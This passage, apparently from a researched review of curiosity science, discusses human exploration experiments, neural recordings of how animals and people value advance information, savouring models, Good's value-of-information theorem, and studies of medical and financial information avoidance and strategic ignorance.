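Abir and colleagues argue that people avoid uncertainty in this way to save mental effort. Weighing uncertainty takes time, and participants decided faster when they repeated their previous choice. People who avoided uncertainty in this way also tended to be better learners overall. But among people equally inclined to seek uncertainty the rest of the time, those with a stronger tendency to avoid it did worse on the test. This suggests that avoidance hinders learning, but that good learners do well despite it. The researchers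 could not test directly whether avoidance saves time, because it occurs on choices that are also harder.

The participants had nothing to fear from the colour of a card, so their avoidance differs from refusing to learn a medical result out of fear. An experimenter who only counts choices could confuse the two.

Effort also affects people's choices, but it may not affect their curiosity. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reports three experiments with 419 people in total. In the first, participants saw trivia questions and learned that they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to get the answer, which took about 3 or 12 seconds. Their average curiosity, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.53 when the answer required 15 presses and 3.56 when it required 60. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect by more than 100 to 1.

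The second experiment let some participants skip answers. They sought 49% of the easy answers and 41% of the laborious ones, yet their curiosity ratings hardly differed between the two. Curiosity still strongly affected their choices. They sought the answer on 5% of trials with the lowest curiosity rating and 83% of trials with the highest. In the third experiment, participants saw the answer only if they solved a word puzzle in time, so their effort could fail. Difficulty again changed what they did but not how curious they said they were.

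The differences in effort were small. A few seconds of key presses do not dampen curiosity, but a month of study might. Still, the experiments show that a choice depends on both how much a person wants to know something and how much effort it takes to find out. The free group's preference for the easiest monsters, for example, may have come more from wanting to finish 250 rounds comfortably than from curiosity about those monsters.

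### A noisy TV for people

Unlike these tasks, Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment on human exploration included a place that kept showing people something different without leading anywhere. Participants saw an image with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk took them to another image. There were 61 images, or states, and participants had to find any of three goals, five times in all. A path of six images led to a goal, but wrong turns led to two "trap" images that sent people back to the start. At the fourth image, one disk led to a region of 50 more images, which contained no money. There, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two jumped to another of the 50 images at random.

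Participants knew that the goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They did not know that the path would take them to the same goal practically every time; the chance of reaching another was about one in 100 million. The computer randomly assigned the value of that goal for each participant. Of the 57 people analysed, 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first success, the 2-franc group had good reason to search for something better, while the 4-franc group had already found the best prize.

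The random region separates the drives for novelty, surprise and information gain, which usually lead people to the same places. Suppose a person has made 200 moves, half of them in the region, so that each of its 50 images has come up about twice, while the image at the entrance has come up perhaps 20 times. If novelty is the negative logarithm of an image's share of all visits, the random images score 4.6 and the entrance scores 2.3, so a person who seeks novelty should go back in. Surprise also stays high in the region, because even a learner who knows the odds gives each image only a 1-in-50 chance of coming next. On the path, where each disk always leads to the same image, surprise drops to almost zero. Information gain fades even in the region, as it does at the coin machine.

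Modirshanechi and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 500 artificial agents of each type, with no reward for reaching a goal. On the first search, all three types reached the goal much faster than agents that moved at random. The median was 57 moves for agents seeking information gain, 68 for novelty and 74 for surprise, compared with 236 for random movement. Over the next four searches, agents seeking information gain spent less and less time in the random region, while those seeking novelty or surprise spent more. By the fifth search, more than half of the surprise-seekers failed to get out within 3,000 moves.

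People also stayed interested in the random region. During the first search, the share of time they spent there rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second, while the share spent in the traps fell by about as much. In later searches, people who had found a less valuable goal tended to spend a larger share of their time in the region (the correlation was about −0.54). The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second to the fifth, although the direct route took only five or six clicks. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back, even though there was no better prize to find.

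Most participants knew how to reach the goal and could have gone straight there. At the end, the researchers gave them a sheet of the images and asked them to draw the connections. For each link on the path, at least three quarters of participants drew it correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path.

To identify the drive, the researchers fitted four models that were identical except for their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise, information gain or nothing. Each model combined this reward with a separate estimate of the money to come. They set the parameters using two thirds of the participants and tested the models on the remaining third, repeating this so that everyone was in the test group once. Novelty was by far the most probable explanation for most people, with information gain second. The novelty model also ranked first in each of the three goal groups and best reproduced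 43 statistics describing what people did.

The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first search and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% by chance. The first figure is only modestly better than guessing. The second is partly due to people having learned a route to a prize by then, and a model without intrinsic reward can also predict that they will follow it. The case for novelty therefore rests on the comparison between models rather than on the novelty model's accuracy.

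### Learning progress or novelty

A person guided by learning progress should eventually leave the random region, as the simulated agents that sought information gain did. The monster and hide-and-seek studies found that people respond to progress, while Modirshanechi and colleagues found that novelty explains behaviour better. Differences between the tasks can explain much of this conflict.

The experiments differed partly in what people were looking for. In the search for francs, any unfamiliar image might have led to a better prize, so seeking novelty was a reasonable way to seek money, while knowing the exact odds of each jump did not help in that way. The chance of a better prize explains why the 2-franc group searched, but not why some of the 4-franc group did. The monster task had no prize to find and paid the same dollar whatever people did. Instructions also mattered there, since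 the group told to learn spent over 50% more time on the random family than the group left free.

The experiments also differed in the kind of noise they used. The random region offered 50 images, and participants clicked to move between them. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to scrolling through social media and distinguish it from passively watching a flickering grey screen. The random monsters and the scattered hiding places offered little variety, so they were more like the coin machine. An experimenter could test whether variety matters by reducing the random region to two images and seeing whether people still return.

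None of the studies tested the two drives on equal terms. In the monster task, a family's novelty depended entirely on how often a person had already chosen it, so Ten and colleagues thought explaining choices by novelty would be circular and left novelty out of their main models. When they added a measure of familiarity, the effects of progress and success rate remained. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested information gain and expect their conclusion to extend to similar quantities such as learning progress. However, their measure estimated the outcomes of each disk separately. A person may realize after a few jumps that the whole region is random, but the models could not represent this.

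Forgetting also complicates the comparison. The models of the francs task allow for fading memory, and a learner who forgets can keep gaining information by relearning the same odds. Continued visits to the random region alone therefore do not rule out information gain. The evidence for novelty is that it fitted the detailed pattern of choices better when every model could forget.

In the francs study, the three models with an intrinsic reward had 27 fitted parameters each, but the participants shared these parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues tested the models on people whose data they had not used for fitting. Ten and colleagues fitted only three parameters, but they fitted them separately for each person and judged the models on the same choices. Overfitting is therefore not a strong reason to prefer the monster study. A better reason for caution about the francs study is its small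 sample, especially the 17 people in the group with no financial reason to explore. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models as summaries of the data and do not claim that the brain works this way.

Progress and novelty probably both drive exploration but affect different decisions. In the adult hide-and-seek study, progress helped predict when people would leave, while novelty better predicted where they would go next. If that holds more generally, a place with endless variety would keep drawing people back even if lack of progress regularly made them leave. An artificial agent could usefully copy the most successful players in the monster study, who differed from the others in paying attention to whether they were still improving. The average participant would be a poor model for avoiding noise.

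### From a satisfying answer to a lasting interest

All of these experiments measure what people choose within a single task, usually in under an hour. They don't show whether one rewarding discovery makes a person want more of the same. *Learning Reinforces Curiosity* sets out two rival predictions. A good answer should reduce curiosity if curiosity is like an appetite, but increase it if people learn from experience what is worth knowing, as they learn which foods taste good.

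In the study, 5,831 people saw trivia questions and practical tips, such as which snack makes good kindling. For each question, they could wait for the answer or skip it, and they rated how satisfying the answers were. After a satisfying answer, they were more curious about later questions than after a disappointing one, but only when the new question was related in meaning to what they had just learned.

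In *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (November 2026), an interview from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, two of the researchers, Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir, compare this to following links from one Wikipedia article to the next. They suggest that a satisfying first encounter with a subject could start a lasting interest, and an unsatisfying one could put a person off.

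That hypothesis is reasonable, and it would help explain how two people with the same ability come to care about different things. But an existing interest could produce the same pattern. Someone who already likes astronomy will probably enjoy an answer about Venus and also want the answer to a question about Mars. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give people the same question and randomly vary how good the answer is. To show that an interest lasts, the experimenter would also have to check whether people return to the subject weeks later without being asked.

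Laboratory experiments that let people choose what to explore are well suited to finding out what makes them stay with an activity or leave it. The researchers control what can be learned, and participants in the monster study had no earlier preferences among the monster families. They reported more interest in the families they had spent more time on, which Ten and colleagues take as a possible sign of early, situation-dependent interest. But the time spent may have influenced the ratings, which participants gave minutes after playing.

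The same control removes much of what might turn a passing interest into a lasting one. An invented monster has no connection to a person's friends, family or plans, and nobody believes that guessing its favourite food isn't for people like them. These experiments can show that people will leave an activity when they stop making progress, but not why a child who is making good progress in mathematics never chooses to do it at home.

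## What brain recordings show about the wish to know

A person's choices can show that they want to know something without showing why. The people who waited to see van Lieshout and colleagues' marbles, for example, may have wanted the knowledge itself, disliked the suspense or enjoyed looking forward to a win. Neuroscientists have tried to separate these motives by recording brain activity during similar choices. Most of their experiments concern information about an upcoming reward, such as a drink of juice, so they reveal less about curiosity about trivia or mathematics.

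### Choosing to find out early

In the standard task, an animal chooses between two options that lead to the same rewards with the same probabilities. After one option, a cue shows what the reward will be, while after the other, the cue is unrelated to the reward and the animal finds out only when the reward arrives. An animal that cared only about the reward would have no reason to prefer either option.

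In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered macaque monkeys water rewards of varying size, and the monkeys sought advance information about the size. The researchers also recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. These neurons respond to reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expected and the one it gets or learns it will get. If a monkey has an even chance of a drink worth 1 or nothing, it expects 0.5 on average. A cue that signals the drink is coming produces an error of +0.5 and the neurons fire faster, while a cue that rules it out produces an error of −0.5 and they fire more slowly. According to the review *To know or not to know?*, these neurons also encode how much the animal values information.

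The same two researchers then studied the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain whose neurons mostly respond the other way, firing more when an outcome is worse than expected. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment. Monkeys chose among three coloured targets that led to an informative cue always, half the time or never, and they preferred the targets that led to one more often. Habenula neurons responded differently to the same cue for the same drink, depending on whether the monkey could count on getting an informative cue. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that the neurons signal errors in predicting information as well as reward, and that animals value information for its own sake.

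Recordings alone cannot show that this activity causes the monkeys' choice, and the conclusion about value depends on their having no other reason to prefer an early cue.

### Activity that builds up before an answer

A monkey seeking information must stay motivated until the information arrives. White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, looked for brain activity that could sustain this motivation. They showed monkeys abstract pictures that predicted juice with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and from connected parts of the striatum and pallidum, two deeper structures that help select actions. Many neurons in these regions responded strongly when the juice was uncertain and weakly when it was certain to come or certain not to. Neurons that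 tracked the expected amount of juice would instead have responded most at 100%.

In this first task, the juice and the news about it arrived together. White and colleagues separated them in a second task, in which a picture signalled a 50% chance of juice in three seconds. After some pictures, the colour of a cue revealed the result one second later, while after others the colour was random. The chance of juice was the same either way, so neurons that anticipated the juice should have behaved identically before the cue. Of 154 neurons that responded to uncertainty, 65 (42%) behaved differently, changing their activity before an informative cue. When the cue was random, many of the same neurons changed their activity later, before the juice, which was then the first news of the result.

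While they waited, the monkeys looked most at the picture with the uncertain outcome, even more than at the picture that guaranteed juice. The neural signal increased spontaneously before they shifted their gaze to the uncertain picture. When the researchers used drugs to disrupt the network, the monkeys became less motivated to seek information. Disruption is stronger evidence than the timing because it shows that the behaviour depends on these regions. But an animal might seek less information because it values information less or because it pays less attention to uncertain objects, so disruption alone does not show what the regions contribute.

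### What people and monkeys will pay

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, measured how much reward people and monkeys would give up to learn their result early. In similar tasks, 565 people earned money and four monkeys earned juice. Each option showed four possible rewards, one of which the computer would pick at random, and the option's colour or texture indicated whether the result would be revealed early. People chose the informative option 69% of the time and gave up an average of 1 cent for it, or 17% of the average expected reward. One monkey gave up 0.048 ml of juice, or 16%.

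Both species gave up more reward for news about the outcome when it was less certain. People paid 1.06 cents for news about an uncertain reward, but still paid 0.72 cents when they already knew what they would get. About two thirds of the price therefore had nothing to do with reducing uncertainty about the reward. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their account.

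The experiment also tested which kind of uncertainty makes information more valuable. Suppose one option pays 0 or 10 cents with equal probability, and another pays 0, 5 or 10 cents with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25%. The second has more entropy (1.5 bits against 1), but the first has a larger standard deviation (5 cents against about 3.5) because its outcomes are always far from the average. People and monkeys both valued information more for options like the first. The value they placed on information therefore depended on how widely the possible rewards were spread, which entropy alone does not measure.

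An artificial agent with a bonus of this kind would ignore a screen of static that had no bearing on its reward, but it would keep giving up some of that reward to learn the results of a random lottery early. The monkeys did this even after extensive training, although no result helped them predict or change the next one.

The researchers recorded from 375 habenula neurons and 294 pallidum neurons in two of the monkeys. Pallidum neurons often responded to only some features of an offer. One responded to information but not to the amount of juice, and another did the reverse. Many habenula neurons combined all the features into a single measure of how much the monkey valued the offer, firing less for better offers. This is similar to how designers of artificial agents add an intrinsic reward to an extrinsic one. When a habenula neuron fired more than usual for an offer, the monkey was less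 likely to choose it.

To test whether this activity affects decisions, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues passed a weak electric current into the habenula for half a second while a monkey looked at an offer. Stimulation during the second of the two offers made the monkeys choose that offer less often, as if it had contained 0.164 ml less juice for one monkey and 0.036 ml less for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no clear effect.

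Stimulation shows that changing brain activity at a particular place and time changes a choice. But the current may also have excited nerve fibres that pass through the habenula from elsewhere. Stimulation appeared to lower the value of an offer by a fixed amount, so it is evidence that the habenula influences choices in general, not the wish to know specifically.

### Knowledge and water in the mouse brain

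Mice will also give up some reward for information. In an experiment described in *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026), thirsty mice chose between two ports with the same chance of water. Both ports released odours, but only those at one revealed whether water was coming. The mice chose the informative port 78% of the time. They still preferred it when it gave less water, as long as the shortfall was no more than 4 to 6 microlitres.

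*Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a possible flaw. Mice usually left the informative port when they smelled that no water was coming, so the information may have spared them a pointless wait. However, mice that left more often did not show a markedly stronger preference for information. Four of the 33 mice at first preferred the uninformative port, but they stayed on the same side when the researchers swapped the ports, which suggests that they simply favoured that side.

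Bussell and colleagues used miniature microscopes to record the activity of 1,138 neurons in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps evaluate options. Some neurons responded to odours that predicted information, others to odours that predicted water, and some to both. In the published version, about 20% of neurons behaved differently when a mouse expected information, according to *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* (2026), from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. A human imaging study, *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information*, found two prefrontal regions that encode reward and information independently. Together with the monkey recordings, this suggests that brains represent the two values separately in some places and combine them in others. The researchers only recorded from the mouse neurons, so they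 have not yet shown that these neurons drive the choice.

A mouse may also prefer information without knowing that it is missing something. In *Information-seeking behavior in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discriminations*, Goto (2026) let six mice ask for a hint before choosing between two images. The mice often asked when the correct answer was already visible, and they did not consistently ask more often when the images were identical and they needed the hint. Goto suggests that past learning and competition between the available responses also influenced their behaviour.

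### Wanting to know or savouring good news

Iigaya and colleagues explain the preference for early news without giving information any value of its own. In their account, animals enjoy looking forward to a reward, which economists call savouring, and they enjoy it more after a pleasant surprise. If a reward $R$ arrives after a delay $T$, the enjoyment at time $t$ is $Re^{-\nu(T-t)}$, which grows as the reward approaches, at a rate set by $\nu$. The value of a cue is the value of the reward plus the value of this anticipation, multiplied by

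$$\eta = \eta_0 + c\,|\delta|,$$

where $\eta_0$ is the ordinary weight of anticipation, $\delta$ is the prediction error that the cue causes and $c$ determines how much a surprise adds.

Suppose a person has an even chance of a reward worth 1, looking forward to a certain reward is also worth 1 over the whole wait, and $\eta_0$ and $c$ are both 1. If the person does not find out early, the anticipation is worth 0.5, half as much as for a certain reward. If the person does find out early, the news is good half the time. Good news is a surprise of 0.5, which raises the value of the anticipation to 1.5. If bad news adds nothing, the average is 0.75, so finding out early is better. Without the boost from surprise, the average would be 0.5, the same as for not finding out, and the person would have no reason to prefer either option.

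The model also reproduces the habenula results. A target that always leads to informative cues offers more savouring, the pleasure of waiting for a reward. A monkey therefore expects more after choosing that target, and the same good cue exceeds its expectations by less. On this account, the neurons' responses reflect ordinary prediction errors about the reward and the savouring, so Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's recordings do not establish that information has a value of its own.

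Pigeons provide some of the best evidence for savouring. In an experiment that Iigaya and colleagues discuss, four pigeons chose between guaranteed food and a 50% chance of food with an early signal of whether it would come. As the wait for food grew longer, they chose the gamble more often. A pigeon that only wanted to avoid uncertainty would have taken the guaranteed food. A wish for information alone doesn't explain the effect of the wait either, because the signal carries one bit of information whether food comes in one second or thirty. After a good signal, some pigeons pecked enthusiastically until the food came, but they were much quieter while waiting for guaranteed food.

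Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *The value of what's to come*, tested the theory by scanning the brains of 39 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Participants knew the chance of seeing a pleasant picture and knew they would wait between 1 and 40 seconds. They could choose to "find out now" whether they would see one or "keep it secret". The longer the wait, the more they preferred to find out.

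Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, followed the predicted course of savouring more closely than the expected value of the picture. The midbrain responded to the surprise, and activity in the hippocampus, which supports memory and imagining the future, linked these two signals. These results show that the brain has signals with the timing the model predicts, but not that people chose early news to savour it. The researchers describe the model as mathematical and leave open which feelings lie behind it.

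Someone who dislikes suspense would also want information more when the wait is longer. The mice preferred information less when the wait was shorter and became indifferent at 1 to 4 seconds. The Zuckerman Institute presents this as some evidence that animals dislike uncertainty, but it fits savouring equally well. The monkeys' preference for information when more was at stake does not distinguish between the two explanations either, because higher stakes also mean bigger surprises to savour.

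Other results are harder to explain by savouring alone. Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, cite findings that rats and people prefer early information about an electric shock even when they cannot avoid the shock. An early warning would give them more time to dread it, though the warning might also help them brace for the shock or relax until it came.

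In Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' study, people mostly avoided risky options and monkeys mostly sought them, yet both placed more value on information about risky options. This counts against theories in which a single mechanism, such as giving extra weight to good outcomes, produces both attitudes to risk and attitudes to information. It does not rule out savouring, because a person could enjoy looking forward to good news and dislike risk for another reason. The effect was also weak in individual people, and was statistically significant and positive in only 12% of them.

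Goh and colleagues measured both motives in one experiment. They scanned 26 people who could squeeze a handgrip to find out early whether they had won 10 cents in a card lottery. Participants saw some of nine cards and won if most of the nine were a particular colour. They were most willing to squeeze when the result was most uncertain, but they also made more effort when they were likely to win. The best of 21 models included both a wish to reduce uncertainty and a preference for good news. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex tracked the combined value, both when people considered the information and when they learned the outcome. The sample was small, but the result suggests that each side of the dispute has identified a real motive.

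### Dopamine and bad news

If dopamine produced a general wish to know, increasing it should make people seek more information. Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* by giving 116 people L-DOPA, a drug that the body converts into dopamine, and another 116 a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Participants invested in a simulated stock market and saw whether the market as a whole had risen or fallen. They could not trade, but they could offer up to 99 pence to see the value of their own shares or to avoid seeing it.

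Charpentier and colleagues had used this task in an earlier study. Vellani and colleagues recount that people were more willing to pay for information when the market was rising and more willing to pay to avoid it when the market was falling. Dopamine-rich parts of the midbrain responded differently to a chance of information depending on whether the news was likely to be good or bad, so they responded to more than the amount of information on offer.

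L-DOPA did not change how much information people wanted overall. Out of 200 decisions, the placebo group paid to know on about 71 and to remain ignorant on about 28, compared with about 73 and 28 in the L-DOPA group. The groups differed in which news they wanted. On average, people on placebo valued information 1.85 pence more when the market had risen than when it had fallen. In the L-DOPA group, the gap was 0.35 pence and did not differ reliably from zero. The drug made people more interested in learning about large losses without affecting their interest in gains, their mood or their expectations about their shares.

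Because the drug was assigned at random, the experiment can show that L-DOPA caused the difference, which a brain scan cannot do. However, it cannot show where in the brain the drug acted, and the statistical evidence for the difference between the groups is modest ($p = 0.032$). The result counts against the idea that more dopamine always means more curiosity, but healthy people may already have enough dopamine for ordinary curiosity, so lowering it might have a different effect.

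### Why a response in a reward area does not prove pleasure

The habenula and the dopamine regions also respond when people look for danger. Trier, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *A distributed subcortical circuit linked to instrumental information-seeking about threat*, used a powerful scanner to observe 23 people as they steered a fish in a game. Players could gather food, which earned money, or check for predators, which stayed hidden until the player looked. When players switched from feeding to checking, activity increased in the habenula, two dopamine-rich regions and the dorsal raphe nucleus, a source of the chemical messenger serotonin. Activity also increased as the danger grew, but it was only weakly related to how much food was available.

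A glimpse of a predator was useful, unlike the information in the standard task, because the player could then hide. We can therefore learn little from this result about curiosity for its own sake. But it shows why a response in a dopamine region is a poor sign that someone expects to enjoy what they find out.

People also seek useless information that makes them feel worse. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, scanned 38 people who won points by inflating a balloon without bursting it. After each round, participants could find out how much further they could have inflated it, usually by waiting a few seconds. The bursting point was random, so knowing it could not help in the next round. They asked to see it after 52% of successful rounds, even though it almost always showed they could have won more, and they felt worse afterwards.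 The caudate, a part of the striatum that also responds to money and other rewards, was more active when they chose to look than when they did not. It was also more active when they discovered they had missed out on points.

Psychologists distinguish wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The caudate's response before the answer fits wanting, but it does not show that people expected to enjoy the answer. The response afterwards cannot be read as pleasure, because the participants' ratings contradict it. Inferring a feeling from activity in a brain region, called reverse inference, is unreliable when the region responds in many situations.

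*Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar separation with disturbing pictures. The analysis covered brain scans from 54 people. Half of them read short descriptions, such as a soldier kicking a civilian in the head or children throwing petals at a wedding, and chose whether to see each picture. The other half saw the same descriptions and pictures without choosing. Those who could choose asked to see 80.6% of the negative pictures and 94.8% of the positive ones, but reported following their curiosity more with the negative ones.

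The striatum was more active when people chose a negative picture than when they chose a positive one, after allowing for the responses of those who only watched. People chose the positive pictures more often, so this activity did not simply reflect preference. The researchers suggest that negative pictures offer more information and create a conflict between wanting to know and not wanting to be upset. They found no such difference when the pictures themselves appeared. When they compared the pattern of brain activity with earlier imaging studies, the ten terms most closely associated with it included "reward" and "monetary", but also "fear".

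Oosterwijk and colleagues included in their analysis only choosers who had asked to see at least 40% of the negative or positive pictures. The scans therefore cannot show how the brain responds in people who turn down most of the pictures they are offered.

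## Surveys and choice studies of people who prefer not to know

Most participants in the brain studies wanted to see what the researchers offered them. Outside the laboratory, many people turn down free information, even about their own health. This conflicts with a theorem that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, a rational person can never expect to do worse by accepting free information before making a decision. Its assumptions sometimes fail, and some people who prefer not to know have good reasons.

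### Why free information should not hurt

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being ill and must decide whether to have a treatment with unpleasant side effects. The patient values the four possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 60 | 80 |
| No treatment | 0 | 100 |

Without more information, treatment has an expected value of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76. Going without has an expected value of 80, so the patient should decline treatment. Suppose the patient can take a free, perfectly accurate test. The patient will have the treatment after a positive result and decline it after a negative one, which gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92. The test is therefore worth 92 − 80 = 12 points. If it were wrong for 10% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, it would still be worth 9.2.

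A test can also be worthless, because its result may not change the patient's decision. Treatment is the better choice only if the chance of illness is above 25%. If a positive result on a weak test raised the chance only to 22%, the patient would decline treatment either way. The value of a test cannot be negative, because the patient can always ignore the result.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through Good's proof and its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If $e_k$ stands for the possible results of a test and $a$ for the available acts, then

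$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e_k]\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,E[U(a)\mid e_k].$$

On the left, the person picks the best act for each result. On the right, they pick a single act for all results, as they would have to without the test. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, spell out what the theorem takes for granted. The main assumptions are these:

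- The information costs nothing in money, time or distress.
- Finding out does not change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.
- The person's choice has no bearing on which state of the world is the true one. Declining treatment, for example, does not make the patient any less likely to have the illness.
- Nobody else reacts harmfully to what the person learns, as an insurer might by raising its prices after a genetic test.
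- The person has precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to act on them.
- The person is certain that they will draw the correct conclusion from the result and then choose the best option.

In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler recounts a common defence of the theorem, which is that every apparent exception involves a hidden downside to learning. For a medical result, the obvious downside is distress. The defence may be correct, but unless someone measures the downside, it can be used to explain away any refusal to learn.

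### How many people avoid medical information

Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimate that 30% of people (95% interval 26.5–34.1%) avoid medical information or are likely to. The estimates vary by disease.

| Condition | Estimated share who avoid information | 95% interval |
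|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

The Alzheimer's estimate is nearly uninformative, because it comes from three studies of 34, 50 and 167 people. The intervals for diabetes and Huntington's disease also overlap. Still, the order of the estimates makes sense, because Huntington's and Alzheimer's are incurable, so a result has less practical value and less distress can outweigh it. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that the laboratory withhold the part that indicates the risk of Alzheimer's. Incurability cannot explain all avoidance, since nearly a third of people avoid information about HIV, for which treatment can extend life.

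These percentages combine different behaviours. Some studies counted people who refused a test, stayed away from doctors or failed to return for a result, while others asked people what they would prefer. Someone who never collects an HIV result may be afraid of it, or may be unable to afford the journey. People with jobs, health insurance and higher incomes avoided information slightly less often, which suggests that practical obstacles cause some of what researchers record as avoidance.

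Offer and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict avoidance, using correlations on a scale from −1 to 1. The strongest predictor was perceived stigma, such as fear of how others would react to a positive HIV test (0.36), though only three studies measured it. People also avoided information more if they felt overloaded by it (0.26), and less if they trusted the medical system (−0.25) or felt able to manage their own health (−0.28). Gender and race made no difference on average. These relationships are moderate, and even stigma accounts for only about 13% of the variation in avoidance between people.

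Across 19 studies, avoidance had an average correlation of 0.00 with how threatening people found the disease, which is surprising if fear is the main cause of avoidance. But the results of individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28. A serious threat makes information both more useful and more frightening, so it may lead some people to seek information and others to avoid it.

In the analysis, 87% of the studies were observational, so these correlations do not establish causes. For example, distrust may keep people away from doctors, but people who stay away also have fewer chances to learn to trust them. About half of the studies came from the United States, and 82% used non-random samples.

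### Investors who stop looking and fathers who do not test

Financial companies record when customers look at their accounts, so researchers can study avoidance without relying on what people say. *Financial Attention*, by Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, found that logins to investment accounts fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors also looked less when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, was high. The data covered 1.1 million investors, according to Columbia Business School's *Expecting Bad News?*. An earlier paper, *The ostrich effect*, found in Scandinavian and American data that investors check their portfolios more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones.

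Ordinary bank customers behave similarly. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel found that people log in to their accounts when their income arrives, and that they log in more when they have cash and less when they have consumer debt. Logins also increase when a balance goes from negative to positive. People in debt arguably have more reason to watch their spending, so this pattern is hard to justify as good money management.

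However, login records do not show why people log in. Someone whose salary has just arrived may log in to pay bills, and an investor may look after a rise because they are thinking of selling. A 9.5% fall in logins also means that most continue. More people logged in during the financial crisis in the last months of 2008, according to *Are You An Ostrich About Investing?* from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. The researchers suggested that curiosity about such a visible crisis may have outweighed the wish not to know.

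Fathers seldom check whether they are biologically related to their children. For *Uncertainty about paternity* (2024), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero commissioned face-to-face interviews with about 1,000 people in Germany and about 1,000 in Spain. On average, Germans estimated that 10% of fathers wrongly believe their child is biologically theirs, and Spaniards estimated 20%. Yet only about 4% of fathers in each country had ordered a DNA test. Among men without children, 38% in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would order one if they had a child.

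Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had predicted this difference. They argue that people avoid information when they expect to regret having it, and that this regret is easier to imagine when the event is close. A father can more easily picture what a bad result would do to his family than a childless man can. But the childless men were answering a hypothetical question, and people do not always do what they predict. Many of the untested fathers may also have had no doubts about paternity. Testing carries a risk if the partner finds out, since 25% of Spanish mothers and 13% of German mothers said they would disapprove or threaten divorce.

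A clearer case comes from the files that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept on citizens, who could read their own files from 1991. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite an estimate that about 40% of adults believed they had a file, and that more than half of these never looked at it. Some feared discovering that friends or relatives had informed on them. These people believed that the information existed and concerned them, so their choice is harder to explain as indifference.

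### Ignorance as an excuse

People can also avoid facts to feel better about what they do to others. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses between getting $6 from option A and $5 from option B. Another person gets $5 from one option and $1 from the other, but the participant does not know which is which. They can find out for free by clicking a button. If A turns out to give the other person $1, the participant has to choose between an extra dollar and being fair.

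Under Good's theorem, no participant has a reason to avoid the button. Participants who care about the other person should click, because the answer might change their choice, while those who care only about money will take A regardless and should not mind whether they know. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues analyzed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in such experiments and found that 40% of participants avoided the information.

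Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could remain ignorant of the consequences than when the researchers told them. This suggests that some of the people who avoided the information were not simply selfish, since selfish people would choose the same way whether or not they knew. If the 60% who looked chose as they would have if told, the other 40% account for the whole drop, and about two in five of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have been generous if they had known.

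A few of these people may not have bothered to click, but many seem to have wanted the extra money without seeing themselves as people who would take it at someone else's expense. This motive differs from fear of an illness because the participant controls the harm and could prevent it by giving up a dollar.

### Beliefs that have a value of their own

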